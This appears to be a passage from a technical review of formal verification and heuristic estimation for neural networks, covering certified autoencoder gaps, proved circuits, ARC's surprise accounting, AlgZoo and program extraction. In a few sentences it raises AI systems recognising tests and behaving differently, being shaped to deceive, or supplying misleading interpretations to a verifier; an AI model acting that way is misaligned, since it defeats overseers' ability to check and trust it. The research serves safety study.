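Before measuring the gap, Ladner and Althoff tested whether the strongest features stay the same across a box. The table gives the overlap between the top 20 features before and after an attack, averaged over layers. An overlap of 1 means all 20 features remain in the top 20, and 0.33 means 10 do.

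| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
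| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

These figures need some care, because the attack searches the whole box, and most points in a box with hundreds of dimensions don't correspond to any sentence. The paper's opening example has this problem. For a request to "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, four of the eight strongest features are biological, and all four disappear at activations found by searching the box. The paper presents this as a synonym attack that replaces "someone" with "somebody", but those activations don't come from the sentence with "somebody" in it. The example shows that the interpretation is fragile in that region, but it doesn't show that changing this word would fool an auditor.

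A change in the features may also be correct. The underlying model itself predicts a different next word for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases, and an accurate stand-in should reflect that.

The $\delta$ bounds deal with this by comparing the stand-in with the model directly. At layer 1 of GPT-2, the autoencoder is within 1 of the real activations, which is about as much as the paraphrases can change them. The gap widens in later layers, and the lower bound rises along with the upper one, so the stand-ins do get worse and the increase is not just due to looser bounds from the solver. The method also works on Llama 3.2 1B, whose autoencoder has 131,072 features. For one-synonym boxes at layer 1 of that model, the median gap is between 0.055 and 0.225.

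### Training a stand-in to be verifiable

Ladner and Althoff also retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2. During training, the solver calculated the set of possible errors across each box, and the training penalised the size of this set. This cut the certified gap by about 90% and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14.

The gap is still large. After retraining, the median bound is about 50, for boxes that typically extend only 0.69 from their centres. In very small boxes, extending 0.01 from the centre, retraining worsened the median bound from 11 to 30, and the bound was at least about 24 in every box. The retrained autoencoder seems to have become more stable partly by reconstructing the original activations less accurately, and Ladner and Althoff acknowledge some loss of this kind.

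Retraining did little to improve the interpretation itself. Of a sentence's 20 strongest features, only two or three are guaranteed to stay in the top 20 across the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 not being very robust, which is plausible given how often its predictions change. But with a gap of 50, the stand-in could also be partly responsible. They also point out that a stand-in may have no feature for something dangerous. A small $\delta$ wouldn't reveal this omission to someone reading the features.

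### Circuits with guarantees

Another common form of interpretation is a circuit, a subset of a network's components that supposedly produces some behaviour. Researchers normally test a circuit on a sample of inputs by ablating all the other components, for example by setting them to zero. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a proof instead of testing on a sample.

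Their method joins the full network and a copy reduced to the circuit, and gives both the same input. The solver α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that their scores for the right answer differ by no more than a set tolerance, for every input in small regions around three chosen images. The search starts with the whole network and checks the components one at a time, removing each if the proof still succeeds without it.

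| Network | Components | Circuit size, from sampling | Circuit size, from proofs | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

All the circuits from the proof-based search hold throughout their regions, because the search keeps only circuits that pass. On average, they need only one to three extra components, but each takes between 3 and 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second.

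The percentages in the last column depend heavily on the test. If the circuit only has to keep the right answer ahead of the runner-up by half the original margin, 73% of the sampled circuits for digits hold, instead of 19.2%. The size of the regions matters even more. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel of a digit change by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the proved circuits grew to an average of 29 of the 31 components, and a circuit that contains nearly the whole network explains very little.

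Setting the other components to zero is also somewhat arbitrary, because they may never all be zero in normal use. Hadad and colleagues therefore prove a second property, that the circuit's output stays close to the network's for any values those components take on inputs from the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by the usual methods, which set the other components to zero or average values, have this property, depending on the network.

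Removing components one at a time can miss much smaller circuits. For example, a network that computes $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 just outputs $x$, so the last term would be enough. But removing either ReLU alone changes the output, so the search stops with the whole network. Hadad and colleagues show that this cannot happen if adding components to a good circuit never makes it worse, and they give conditions under which their two guarantees together ensure that property.

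*Certified Circuits* (2026) proves instead that the circuit it finds would stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset. It runs circuit discovery on versions of the dataset with random examples deleted, and abstains on components where the results are unclear. This addresses a real weakness of circuit discovery, but a method could still find the same wrong circuit every time.

### Attention heads in GPT-2

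The networks in those circuit proofs classify images or guide aircraft, and none has more than about 270,000 weights. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) work with GPT-2, but they prove properties of single attention heads. An attention layer usually contains several heads, each of which divides up attention in its own way. The researchers ask whether behavior observed in a head on one input also occurs on all slightly different inputs.

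Zhang and colleagues certify three such properties: which token gets the most attention, whether a chosen group of tokens gets at least a certain share, and how concentrated the attention is. Their bounds use the fact that the shares add up to one. If three tokens have shares of 0.5–0.7, 0.3–0.5 and 0.2–0.4, the ranges alone would allow the first two to tie at 0.5. But the first and third tokens together get at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second, so the first always gets the most attention.

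One test used 60 sentences with a repeated name to examine two heads in GPT-2's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10. Earlier researchers had identified these as "duplicate-token heads", which attend from the second occurrence of a word to the first. The first row of the table gives the number of sentences on which each head behaves this way, and the other rows give the number on which its main target provably stays the same.

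| Change allowed in each input value | Head 0.10 | Head 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 36 |
| 0.0005 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 57 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary inspection cannot reveal the difference between the heads. This seems overstated, since the heads already differ on the unaltered sentences, 60 to 36. The proofs do show that the second head is far more fragile than that gap suggests.

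These regions are too small to contain another sentence, because a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word. The certificates therefore cover small numerical changes inside the model, but not changes a user could make by typing something else.

Beyond the first layer, the results are not quite proofs. The method approximates the earlier layers with a linear function and needs a bound on the approximation error. Zhang and colleagues have a provable bound, but for their main results they estimate the error from samples and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Attacks found no counterexample to any of the method's certificates across 450 test cases, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that the certificates are correct.

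Even with this help, the method gets weaker as models grow. In GPT-2's second layer, it certifies the main target of attention in 47.9% of cases, while attacks suggest that the target is stable in up to 78.1%. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, the figures are 41.1% and 90.9%, with the allowed change halved. Each example takes about 45 minutes on this larger model.

An attention head can be stable without being important. In a toy network with 1,218 weights, the head with the steadier attention was the dispensable one. The other head's attention varied because it depended on the content of the input.

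### From a local match to a theorem about behaviour

The table sorts the main results by claim.

| Claim | Small networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The interpretation matches on every input | One ReLU layer for modular addition; networks of 128 neurons that combine shuffles | None |
| The interpretation matches near given inputs | Circuits in networks with up to about 270,000 weights (Hadad and colleagues) | Single layers of models with up to 2.6 billion weights (Ladner and Althoff); attention heads in GPT-2's first layer (Zhang and colleagues) |
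| The network behaves well on every input | High accuracy on the largest of four numbers and on combining shuffles; the car and vancomycin controllers | None |

A match on every input could lead to a theorem about behaviour. If a stand-in is always within $\delta$ of a layer, and later layers multiply that error by at most $K$, then the original model also does anything the modified model does with a margin above $K\delta$. Wu and colleagues used this argument for their networks that combine shuffles. Applying it to GPT-2 would mean carrying an error of about 50 from layer 6 through every later layer.

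Ladner and Althoff propose verifying the whole model one block at a time. Each block, an attention layer and the MLP layer after it, would have a box of permitted inputs, and the solver would show that the block's outputs always fall inside the next block's box. Contracts between the functions of a program work the same way. So far this check fails because each box comes from running paraphrases through the real model, and the box at layer 6 of GPT-2 is about five times too small to contain the inputs that could reach it according to the solver's calculations. Larger boxes would also make the gaps larger.

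Even if the boxes did fit, the theorem would cover only one sentence and its paraphrases. A theorem about every input would need boxes that hold for any text, and the certified gaps already grow quickly with small boxes.

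## Why do shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, and is strict proof the right goal?

A shorter proof skips some calculations and has to allow for the worst results they could have given. If an interpretation explains the skipped part, the worst case is close to the actual result and the guarantee is only slightly weaker. Otherwise, the proof has to allow for many small errors all adding up in the same direction, which rarely happens in practice. This is why the shorter proofs about the four-number networks guarantee less, and the error terms in the crosscoder bound grow in a similar way.

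A short proof can still give a strong guarantee. The proof about the four-number loop is short and exact because its invariant explains the loop completely, but interpretations of trained networks nearly always leave something unexplained.

### How small errors compound

In the four-number networks, the largest piece of the attention table $A$ alone approximates the whole table very well, because that piece's singular value, a standard measure of size, is about 620 times that of the next piece. But $A$ is a product of four smaller matrices, and multiplying them out is one of the steps that a shorter proof is meant to avoid.

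Gross and colleagues tried simplifying the separate matrices instead, keeping the largest piece of each and bounding the remainder. The remainders were small, but the bound on their combined effect was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the guarantee on accuracy was trivial.

A simpler product shows how this happens. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be 64 × 64 matrices in which every entry is either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. An entry of their product is

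$$(XYZ)_{il} = \sum_{j=1}^{64}\sum_{k=1}^{64} X_{ij}\,Y_{jk}\,Z_{kl},$$

which has 4,096 terms, each $+\varepsilon^3$ or $-\varepsilon^3$. If all the terms have the same sign, the entry has size $4{,}096\,\varepsilon^3$. If the signs are like coin tosses, most of the terms cancel, and the typical size is $\sqrt{4{,}096}\,\varepsilon^3 = 64\,\varepsilon^3$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst case is about 4.1 and the typical case about 0.06. Every further matrix multiplies the ratio between them by 8, so for a product of ten matrices the worst case is about 134 million times the typical one.

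It's tempting to dismiss the worst case because the signs look random. But take four lists of 64 random signs, $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$, and let

$$X_{ij} = \varepsilon\,p_i q_j, \qquad Y_{jk} = \varepsilon\,q_j r_k, \qquad Z_{kl} = \varepsilon\,r_k s_l.$$

About half the entries of each matrix are negative, in no obvious order. But in the product, every $q_j$ and $r_k$ appears twice and cancels, so all 4,096 terms have the same sign and the entry reaches its worst case. A proof has to rule out patterns like this.

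A verifier can sometimes lower the bound by calculating the largest singular value of $Y$, which is about $16\,\varepsilon$ if the signs are random and $64\,\varepsilon$ if they follow the pattern. For random signs, the bound falls to about $1{,}024\,\varepsilon^3$. Calculating the singular value takes roughly as much work as multiplying the matrices, which would give the exact answer, but singular values remain useful when ReLU layers make multiplying out impossible. The lower bound is still 16 times the typical size, and for ten matrices the same method leaves it about 2,000 times too high.

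Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise, where "structureless" means only that nobody has found a pattern in the noise. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why these errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a better interpretation wouldn't solve the problem, because there would be nothing more to interpret.

### ARC's case against strict proof

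The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to check whether AI systems are safe, funded the research on the four-number networks. ARC concluded from the results that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal" (*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, 2024).

The argument is that a proof must account for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways that have nothing to do with how it gets its answers. Dismissing those interactions requires proving that they contain no hidden pattern, and such proofs are notoriously hard to find. For instance, the digits of π look random, which suggests that one in ten of them is a zero. Hardly any mathematician doubted this when ARC was writing, but nobody had proved it.

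ARC gives an example from an image-recognition network. One neuron detects curves crudely, and a later neuron uses its output to detect them better. The weights between the two show the connection clearly. But proving that the later neuron responds to curves would also require showing that no "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere cancels the signal. Interpretability researchers normally assume there is no such neuron unless somebody finds one.

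ARC proposes making this assumption a general rule, which is to make the best estimate assuming the network has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and to revise it if more structure turns up. For the product of three matrices, the first estimate of an entry would be zero, with an expected error of around $64\,\varepsilon^3$. If someone then pointed out the lists $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$, the estimate would change to exactly $4{,}096\,\varepsilon^3\,p_i s_l$.

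The same idea applies to the four-number networks. On the input 30, 29, 29, 29, the estimated margin is only 1.5, so a proof that doesn't calculate the direct path's effect must count the input as wrong. An estimate can instead treat that effect as a random number. If the effect's standard deviation were 3, the network would get the input right with a probability of about 69%, so the input would count as 0.69 of a right answer. Over many such inputs, the errors should mostly cancel.

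Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, estimated the accuracy of one of these networks with a method that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the results were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

ARC is probably right that bounding every leftover separately won't work for large networks, but it hasn't shown that no proof can work. Unlike the digits of π, a network's weights are a finite list of numbers, and a verifier can check them for particular patterns, as with the singular values of $Y$. It's less clear that such checks could be both short enough and thorough enough for a large network.

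### Estimating without samples

ARC now calls such an estimate a mechanistic estimate. Researchers deduce a network's behaviour from its structure, whereas in ordinary testing they run the network on a sample of inputs and assume that it behaves similarly on the rest. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer of ARC admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition, but his rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have.

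Winer's example concerns the roughly one billion whole numbers up to $2^{30}$. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The problem is to find the average score.

One could score 1,000 random numbers and take their average. This would typically be wrong by about 0.03. The mechanistic approach starts by presuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the score of one number is no guide to the score of another. The first estimate is therefore zero. Scoring 1,000 numbers replaces 1,000 of the zeros in the total with known values but leaves the other billion alone:

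$$\text{sampling: } \frac{\text{sum of the 1,000 scores}}{1{,}000}, \qquad\qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{\text{sum of the 1,000 scores}}{2^{30}}.$$

If the presumptions are right, the true average is typically about 0.00003 from zero, and the mechanistic estimate is off by about the same amount. The estimate is then roughly a thousand times more accurate than sampling.

If they are wrong, Winer says, the estimate could be terrible. Mathematicians had already proved that the scores balance out in the long run. The presumption of independence was still unproved in June 2026, when Winer noted that it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Novaknown describes Claude's Lean proof of that hypothesis, which came later that year. Strictly, the hypothesis implies only that the total grows little faster than the square root of the number of terms, but this estimate relies on that part.

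ARC conjectures that estimates like this are always available. According to the matching sampling principle, for any amount of computation, some mechanistic method has a mean squared error no higher than that of random sampling, if it is given suitable advice about the network's structure. The intuition is that deliberately choosing what to check should never be worse than checking at random.

This is a bold claim. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that it would mean someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. Most of the difficulty may also lie in finding the "suitable advice" that the claim assumes.

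ARC wants to beat sampling because the failures it worries about most may be too rare to turn up in a sample. A test on a million inputs will probably miss a failure that happens once in a billion. A capable AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Counting surprises

An estimate can be accurate by luck, or because its author adjusted it until it fitted. To measure how much an explanation really explains, ARC uses surprise accounting. It measures surprise in bits, where an event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$, so that a correctly guessed coin toss counts as one bit. The total is

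$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise that remains given the explanation}.$$

The first part counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been otherwise. It corresponds to the length of a proof, and the second part corresponds to how loose the proof's bound is. Both are in bits, so one can add them and compare explanations by their totals.

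ARC demonstrates this on a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit has two halves, each with seven gates, and a final gate that combines them. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation notices | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
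| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs has a one-half chance of being TRUE, so each carries one bit of surprise and the total is 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Explaining that the last gate is an OR takes one bit and reduces the surprise of each output to $\log_2(1/0.75) \approx 0.415$ bits.

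The next step compares the NOT gates in the two halves at 15 places. In the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT, the other doesn't, and in later layers the halves always match. This makes their outputs slightly more likely to differ, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 78%. Specifying the pattern takes 15 bits, almost exactly as many as it saves, so on its own it explains very little.

It becomes useful when combined with the last observation, that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. For example, if one half computes "$x$ and $y$", the other computes "not $x$, or not $y$", which is true exactly when the first is false. So one or the other is always true, which makes the OR of both always true. This takes seven more bits and leaves no surprise.

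ARC had built the circuit by choosing one half at random and making the other its exact opposite, so there was no further structure to find. In general, ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. For a network that has only memorised a list of facts, the list itself could be a complete explanation.

Unlike the final explanation of the circuit, the one in the second row of the table is not a proof, but it already removes more than half of the surprise. If the goal is strict proof, this partial progress counts only if it can be turned into a bound.

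### AlgZoo

Trained networks are harder to explain than this circuit. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the numbers one at a time and update a few ReLU neurons after each:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t), \qquad \text{logits} = W^{oh} h_n.$$

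| Weights | Neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | No |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the 10-weight network led to a perfect version in which every weight is 1 or −1. After the network processes both numbers, its two neurons hold $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. The logit for the first position is the first value minus the second. This equals $x_1 - x_0$, which is positive exactly when the first number is smaller.

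The trained network does nearly the same thing. The difference between its logits has the form $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, with different values of $a_0$ and $a_1$ in each of six regions. In four of the regions, the answer is always right. In the other two, it would be right if $a_0$ and $a_1$ were equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when $x_0$ and $x_1$ are almost identical. This gives a calculated error rate of about 1 input in 13,000, which is close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate as precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs.

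The total surprise is about 40 bits. ARC counts 14 bits for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the regions where the answer is always right, and 22 for the two near-equalities. Making those coefficients nearly equal probably required optimization during training, so ARC is fairly confident that nothing important is missing.

This analysis checks every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially as the network reads more numbers. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

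The 432-weight network has too many regions for this, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable purpose. Two of them, numbers 2 and 4, work as a pair. Neuron 2 holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it (zero counts as the largest so far if every number is negative). If the network reads 0.5, 1.2 and 0.9, the pair goes through these values:

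| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The sum equals the largest number so far, which is the invariant of the four-number loop. Training produced this invariant, and a short induction proves that it would hold if the weights in this part of the network were exactly 1, −1 and 0.

The weights are only close to these values, and ARC hasn't worked out how the resulting errors build up. ARC could identify three more neurons. One holds the maximum of the numbers so far, minus the latest number, and the other two hold the same thing with one earlier number left out of the maximum. Maximums that leave out one number are useful for the task. For the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out each number in turn gives 9, 7 and 9. Only leaving out the second number lowers the maximum, which shows that the second number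 is the largest and that the second-largest is 7. ARC built a network by hand that calculates all ten of these maximums for a list of ten numbers and is 99% accurate. But it needs 22 neurons, so the trained network, with only 16, can't be doing quite the same thing. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match them to anything in the hand-built version.

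So trained weights can contain a real invariant, but finding it isn't enough to determine how accurate the network is. ARC has published the 432-weight network as a challenge and would regard an estimate that matches sampling as a major breakthrough. A language model can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so anyone who hopes to understand language models completely should presumably be able to explain this network first.

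### Random networks

ARC has made faster progress on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied networks of ordinary ReLU layers with random weights. They tried to estimate the average output over random inputs for one particular set of weights, rather than an average over all networks.

Their method, cumulant propagation, passes a description of the activations from layer to layer instead of individual inputs. Suppose two independent neurons each receive an input from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. A formula gives each neuron's average after the ReLU as about 0.40. If a neuron in the next layer has weights 1 and −0.5, its average input is $0.40 - 0.20 = 0.20$, and a similar calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.65. Treating this input as another bell curve gives an estimate of 0.37 for the average after the second ReLU.

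The true average is 0.32. The estimate is too high because the input to the second ReLU doesn't follow a bell curve. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many inputs, so the approximation is much better. Averages and covariances are the first two orders of quantities called cumulants. The method can also track higher orders, which describe how far the activations depart from a bell curve. If a network has $n$ neurons in each layer and the method tracks cumulants up to order $K$, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$.

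Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, their best method needs about $n$ times less computation than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide agreed with it. The method was about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient for those with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version began to do worse than sampling.

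The method did especially well on rare events. In one experiment, it used about as much computation as sampling 5,695 inputs, and its error was below 30% even for events that happen about once in 570,000 inputs. A sample of 5,695 inputs would usually contain no such event.

To improve on this, ARC launched a contest in May 2026, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and sampling did best. According to jamesrahenry, who ranked 133rd of 311 at the time of writing, one team calculated that even a perfect version of the standard formula would have placed about fifth.

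For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep to give structure-based methods a better chance, as AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains. Those methods then did far better. *Everything we tried* (504aldo, 2026) describes an entry, coded entirely by Claude, that ranked about tenth in September and beat sampling by a factor of about 200 by the entrant's own measurements.

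Some of these gains came from observed patterns that nobody can explain. 504aldo halved the error by assuming that part of the fourth-order cumulants is proportional to the covariances, using one number per layer fitted to eight example networks. In Phase 1, two teams found that multiplying their estimates by about 0.992 made them three times as accurate, and jamesrahenry reports that nobody could derive this number. Such methods arguably break Winer's rule, since they assume that new networks will resemble the ones already studied.

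### Estimates can be wrong

Unlike a proved bound, which is true even when it is useless, an estimate can be badly wrong without warning. For the three matrices with hidden lists of signs, ARC's default estimate is zero, with an expected error of $64\,\varepsilon^3$, but the true value is 64 times the expected error.

ARC replies that if an estimate that works for most networks is far off for a particular network, some structure in that network must explain the error, and pointing out the structure will fix the estimate. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. Even if the principle is true, someone still has to notice the error and find the structure. Sampling would reveal an error in the estimate of an ordinary failure rate, but probably not if the failure happens once in a billion inputs.

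The theorem from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues is partly reassuring because it is a strict proof of how accurate the estimates are on average. If the average squared error over random networks is at most $\varepsilon^2$, at most 1 in 100 of those networks can have an error above $10\,\varepsilon$. But this applies only to networks with random weights. Training selects weights to perform a task, so a trained network could easily be one of the exceptions.

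The selection might even work against the person making the estimate. Winer points out that most cryptographers believe a strong form of obfuscation is possible, which rewrites a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone hid a network's algorithm this way, studying the finished weights would not reveal it. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

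This could work in principle, since a pattern may be much easier to spot while it is forming. But Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into better estimates, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". The plan also needs the cooperation of whoever trains the network. It wouldn't help with a finished network whose developer kept no record of its training.

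Others doubt that the approach will ever work on real models. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for over a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why the experience left him skeptical. One difficulty is that a language model has to learn many facts with no deeper reason behind them, such as which surname usually follows "Barack". An estimator would have to treat these facts as given without also treating some dangerous behaviour as just another fact about the model.

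Real inputs are also a problem, because no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. Winer proposes learning about the inputs from samples but analysing the model mechanistically. Training has shaped the model to look good to people and possibly to deceive them, while nothing has shaped the world's data for that purpose. The distinction is reasonable, but it becomes less reassuring as AI systems write more of the text that other AI systems read.

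Estimates don't solve the specification problem either. To estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, someone has to define "catastrophe" as a mathematical function of the model's output. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's work is the question of what to align a model to.

### The case for keeping strict proof

The best reason to keep strict proof as the goal is that a proved bound stays valid even when a model is trained to lower it. ARC hopes eventually to train models to have a low estimated chance of catastrophe. Gradient descent could lower that estimate by making the model safer, or by finding weights for which the estimate is wrong. A proved upper bound rules out the second case, so if training lowers the bound to one in a million, the true chance is at most one in a million.

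An untrusted AI could also safely supply the interpretation to a verifier like the one for networks that combine shuffles. Misleading advice could make a mechanistic estimate worse, however, and ARC doesn't yet have a general way to prevent this. A proof also needs only the finished weights, regardless of how the network was trained. For an obfuscated network, the bound would probably be vacuous, but it wouldn't falsely reassure anyone.

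However, proved bounds are far too loose for rare failures. On the four-number task, the cubic proof's guarantee allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers, while the networks make about 13,000. If one of those answers were catastrophic, a bound this loose would give no useful information about its probability. An estimate might, and that is the strongest argument in ARC's favour.

Gross and colleagues also suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with "typical-case heuristic guarantees", so the two sides are closer than ARC's word "unworkable" implies. Whether to use a proof or an estimate depends on what could go wrong. For a controller with five inputs, a solver can already prove the required property, so there is little reason to accept an estimate. For a large model whose failures are rare but not deliberately hidden, an estimate would probably be more useful than a vacuous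 proof.

Neither is available yet for large trained networks. When ARC announced its contest, it still described the problem as challenging "even for tiny models". Its results for random networks depend on the weights having no pattern, and training introduces patterns.

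## Can the network be changed or replaced to make proof easier?

Researchers who prove bounds or make estimates usually take a trained network as it is. The seL4 team, by contrast, designed the kernel with the proof in mind and could change it when a proof failed. People who build learned systems could also change what they deploy. They could extract an ordinary program from the network and run that instead, train the network to have a simpler structure, or keep the network unchanged and check each answer.

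### Extracting a program

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that neural networks have an advantage over conventional programs only during training. Gradient descent can improve a network a little at a time, but nobody can search the space of all Python programs that way. Once a network has found a good algorithm, a conventional program should be able to run it just as efficiently. They therefore want powerful AI systems to consist of code that comes with a proof, and expect that these systems "will generally not be neural networks". A language model could write the code directly, or another AI could work it out from the trained weights.

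*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a tool that extracts programs from small recurrent networks. Like ARC's networks that find the second-largest number, these networks read a list one item at a time and update a few stored values, called the hidden state, after each item. They also give an output at every step.

The tool works in four steps.

1. It searches for a very small network that gets a whole batch of test examples right.
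2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It looks for clusters in the hidden states and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they fit the formula $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ = 1, 2, 4 and 5.
4. It searches for a short formula that gives the next label from the current label and input, and puts this formula in a Python loop.

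One network adds two binary numbers, reading a digit of each at a time from right to left. Its hidden states form four clusters, which correspond to two bits, the output digit and the carry. If $s$ and $t$ are the next two digits, the extracted program repeats these lines:

```
digit := carry xor s xor t
carry := (carry + s + t > 1)
```

This is ordinary addition with carrying, which the network had learned from examples.

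MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples, solved 30 but missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. (Today's language models would presumably do much better.) The networks had learned all 62 tasks, so MIPS's 30 failures were in extracting the program. In some cases, noise gave a few hidden states the wrong label. In others, the network stored information in continuous values that didn't form clusters. One of the tasks MIPS failed on was finding the largest number so far, which is the task of the four-number loop.

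Even the stranger programs are easy to verify. The one for a running total sets $a$ to 884, subtracts each number from it, and outputs $884 - a$. Its invariant is just that $a$ equals 884 minus the total so far.

### Does the proof apply to the network?

Michaud and colleagues translated the addition program into Dafny, added annotations by hand, and proved that it adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly. This theorem applies to the network only if someone also proves that the network matches the program. In this case there are only about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, so one could check the network directly by running it on all of them.

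Refinement could provide the missing proof for longer numbers. The relation would link a hidden state to a digit and a carry if the state lies within some distance $r$ of the centre of the cluster for that pair. There are four clusters and four possible pairs of input digits, so a solver would have 16 cases to check. In each case, it would have to show that every state in the cluster leads to a state in the correct next cluster. Together with a check on the outputs, this would prove by induction that the network adds numbers of any length. The proof would fail if the network magnified small deviations, because the state could then drift out of its cluster.

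*DeCompCert* (2026) does something comparable for software by reconstructing source programs from machine code that CompCert produced for Arm processors. Many source programs could fit the same machine code, so the tool proposes candidates and uses a validator to check each against the low-level code. For some compiler passes, the check is an exact round trip. A program extracted from a network can't be checked this way, because training a new network on the program's answers wouldn't reproduce the original weights.

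Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the problem by discarding the network. The program that replaces it must then do the whole task, which is realistic for addition, but people mostly use networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program. Tegmark and Omohundro call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification, and that messiness also makes it hard to extract a program. They hope that AI will eventually do the extraction. Even then, a program that replaced a language model would need to store all the knowledge in the model, so their expectation that it would perform just as well seems optimistic.

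They also argue that proof is the only safe option. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This is correct, but it doesn't limit the length of the proof. For example, brute force could in principle prove the exact accuracy of a network that picks the largest of 20 numbers, but the calculation would take far too long.

### Training networks with few connections

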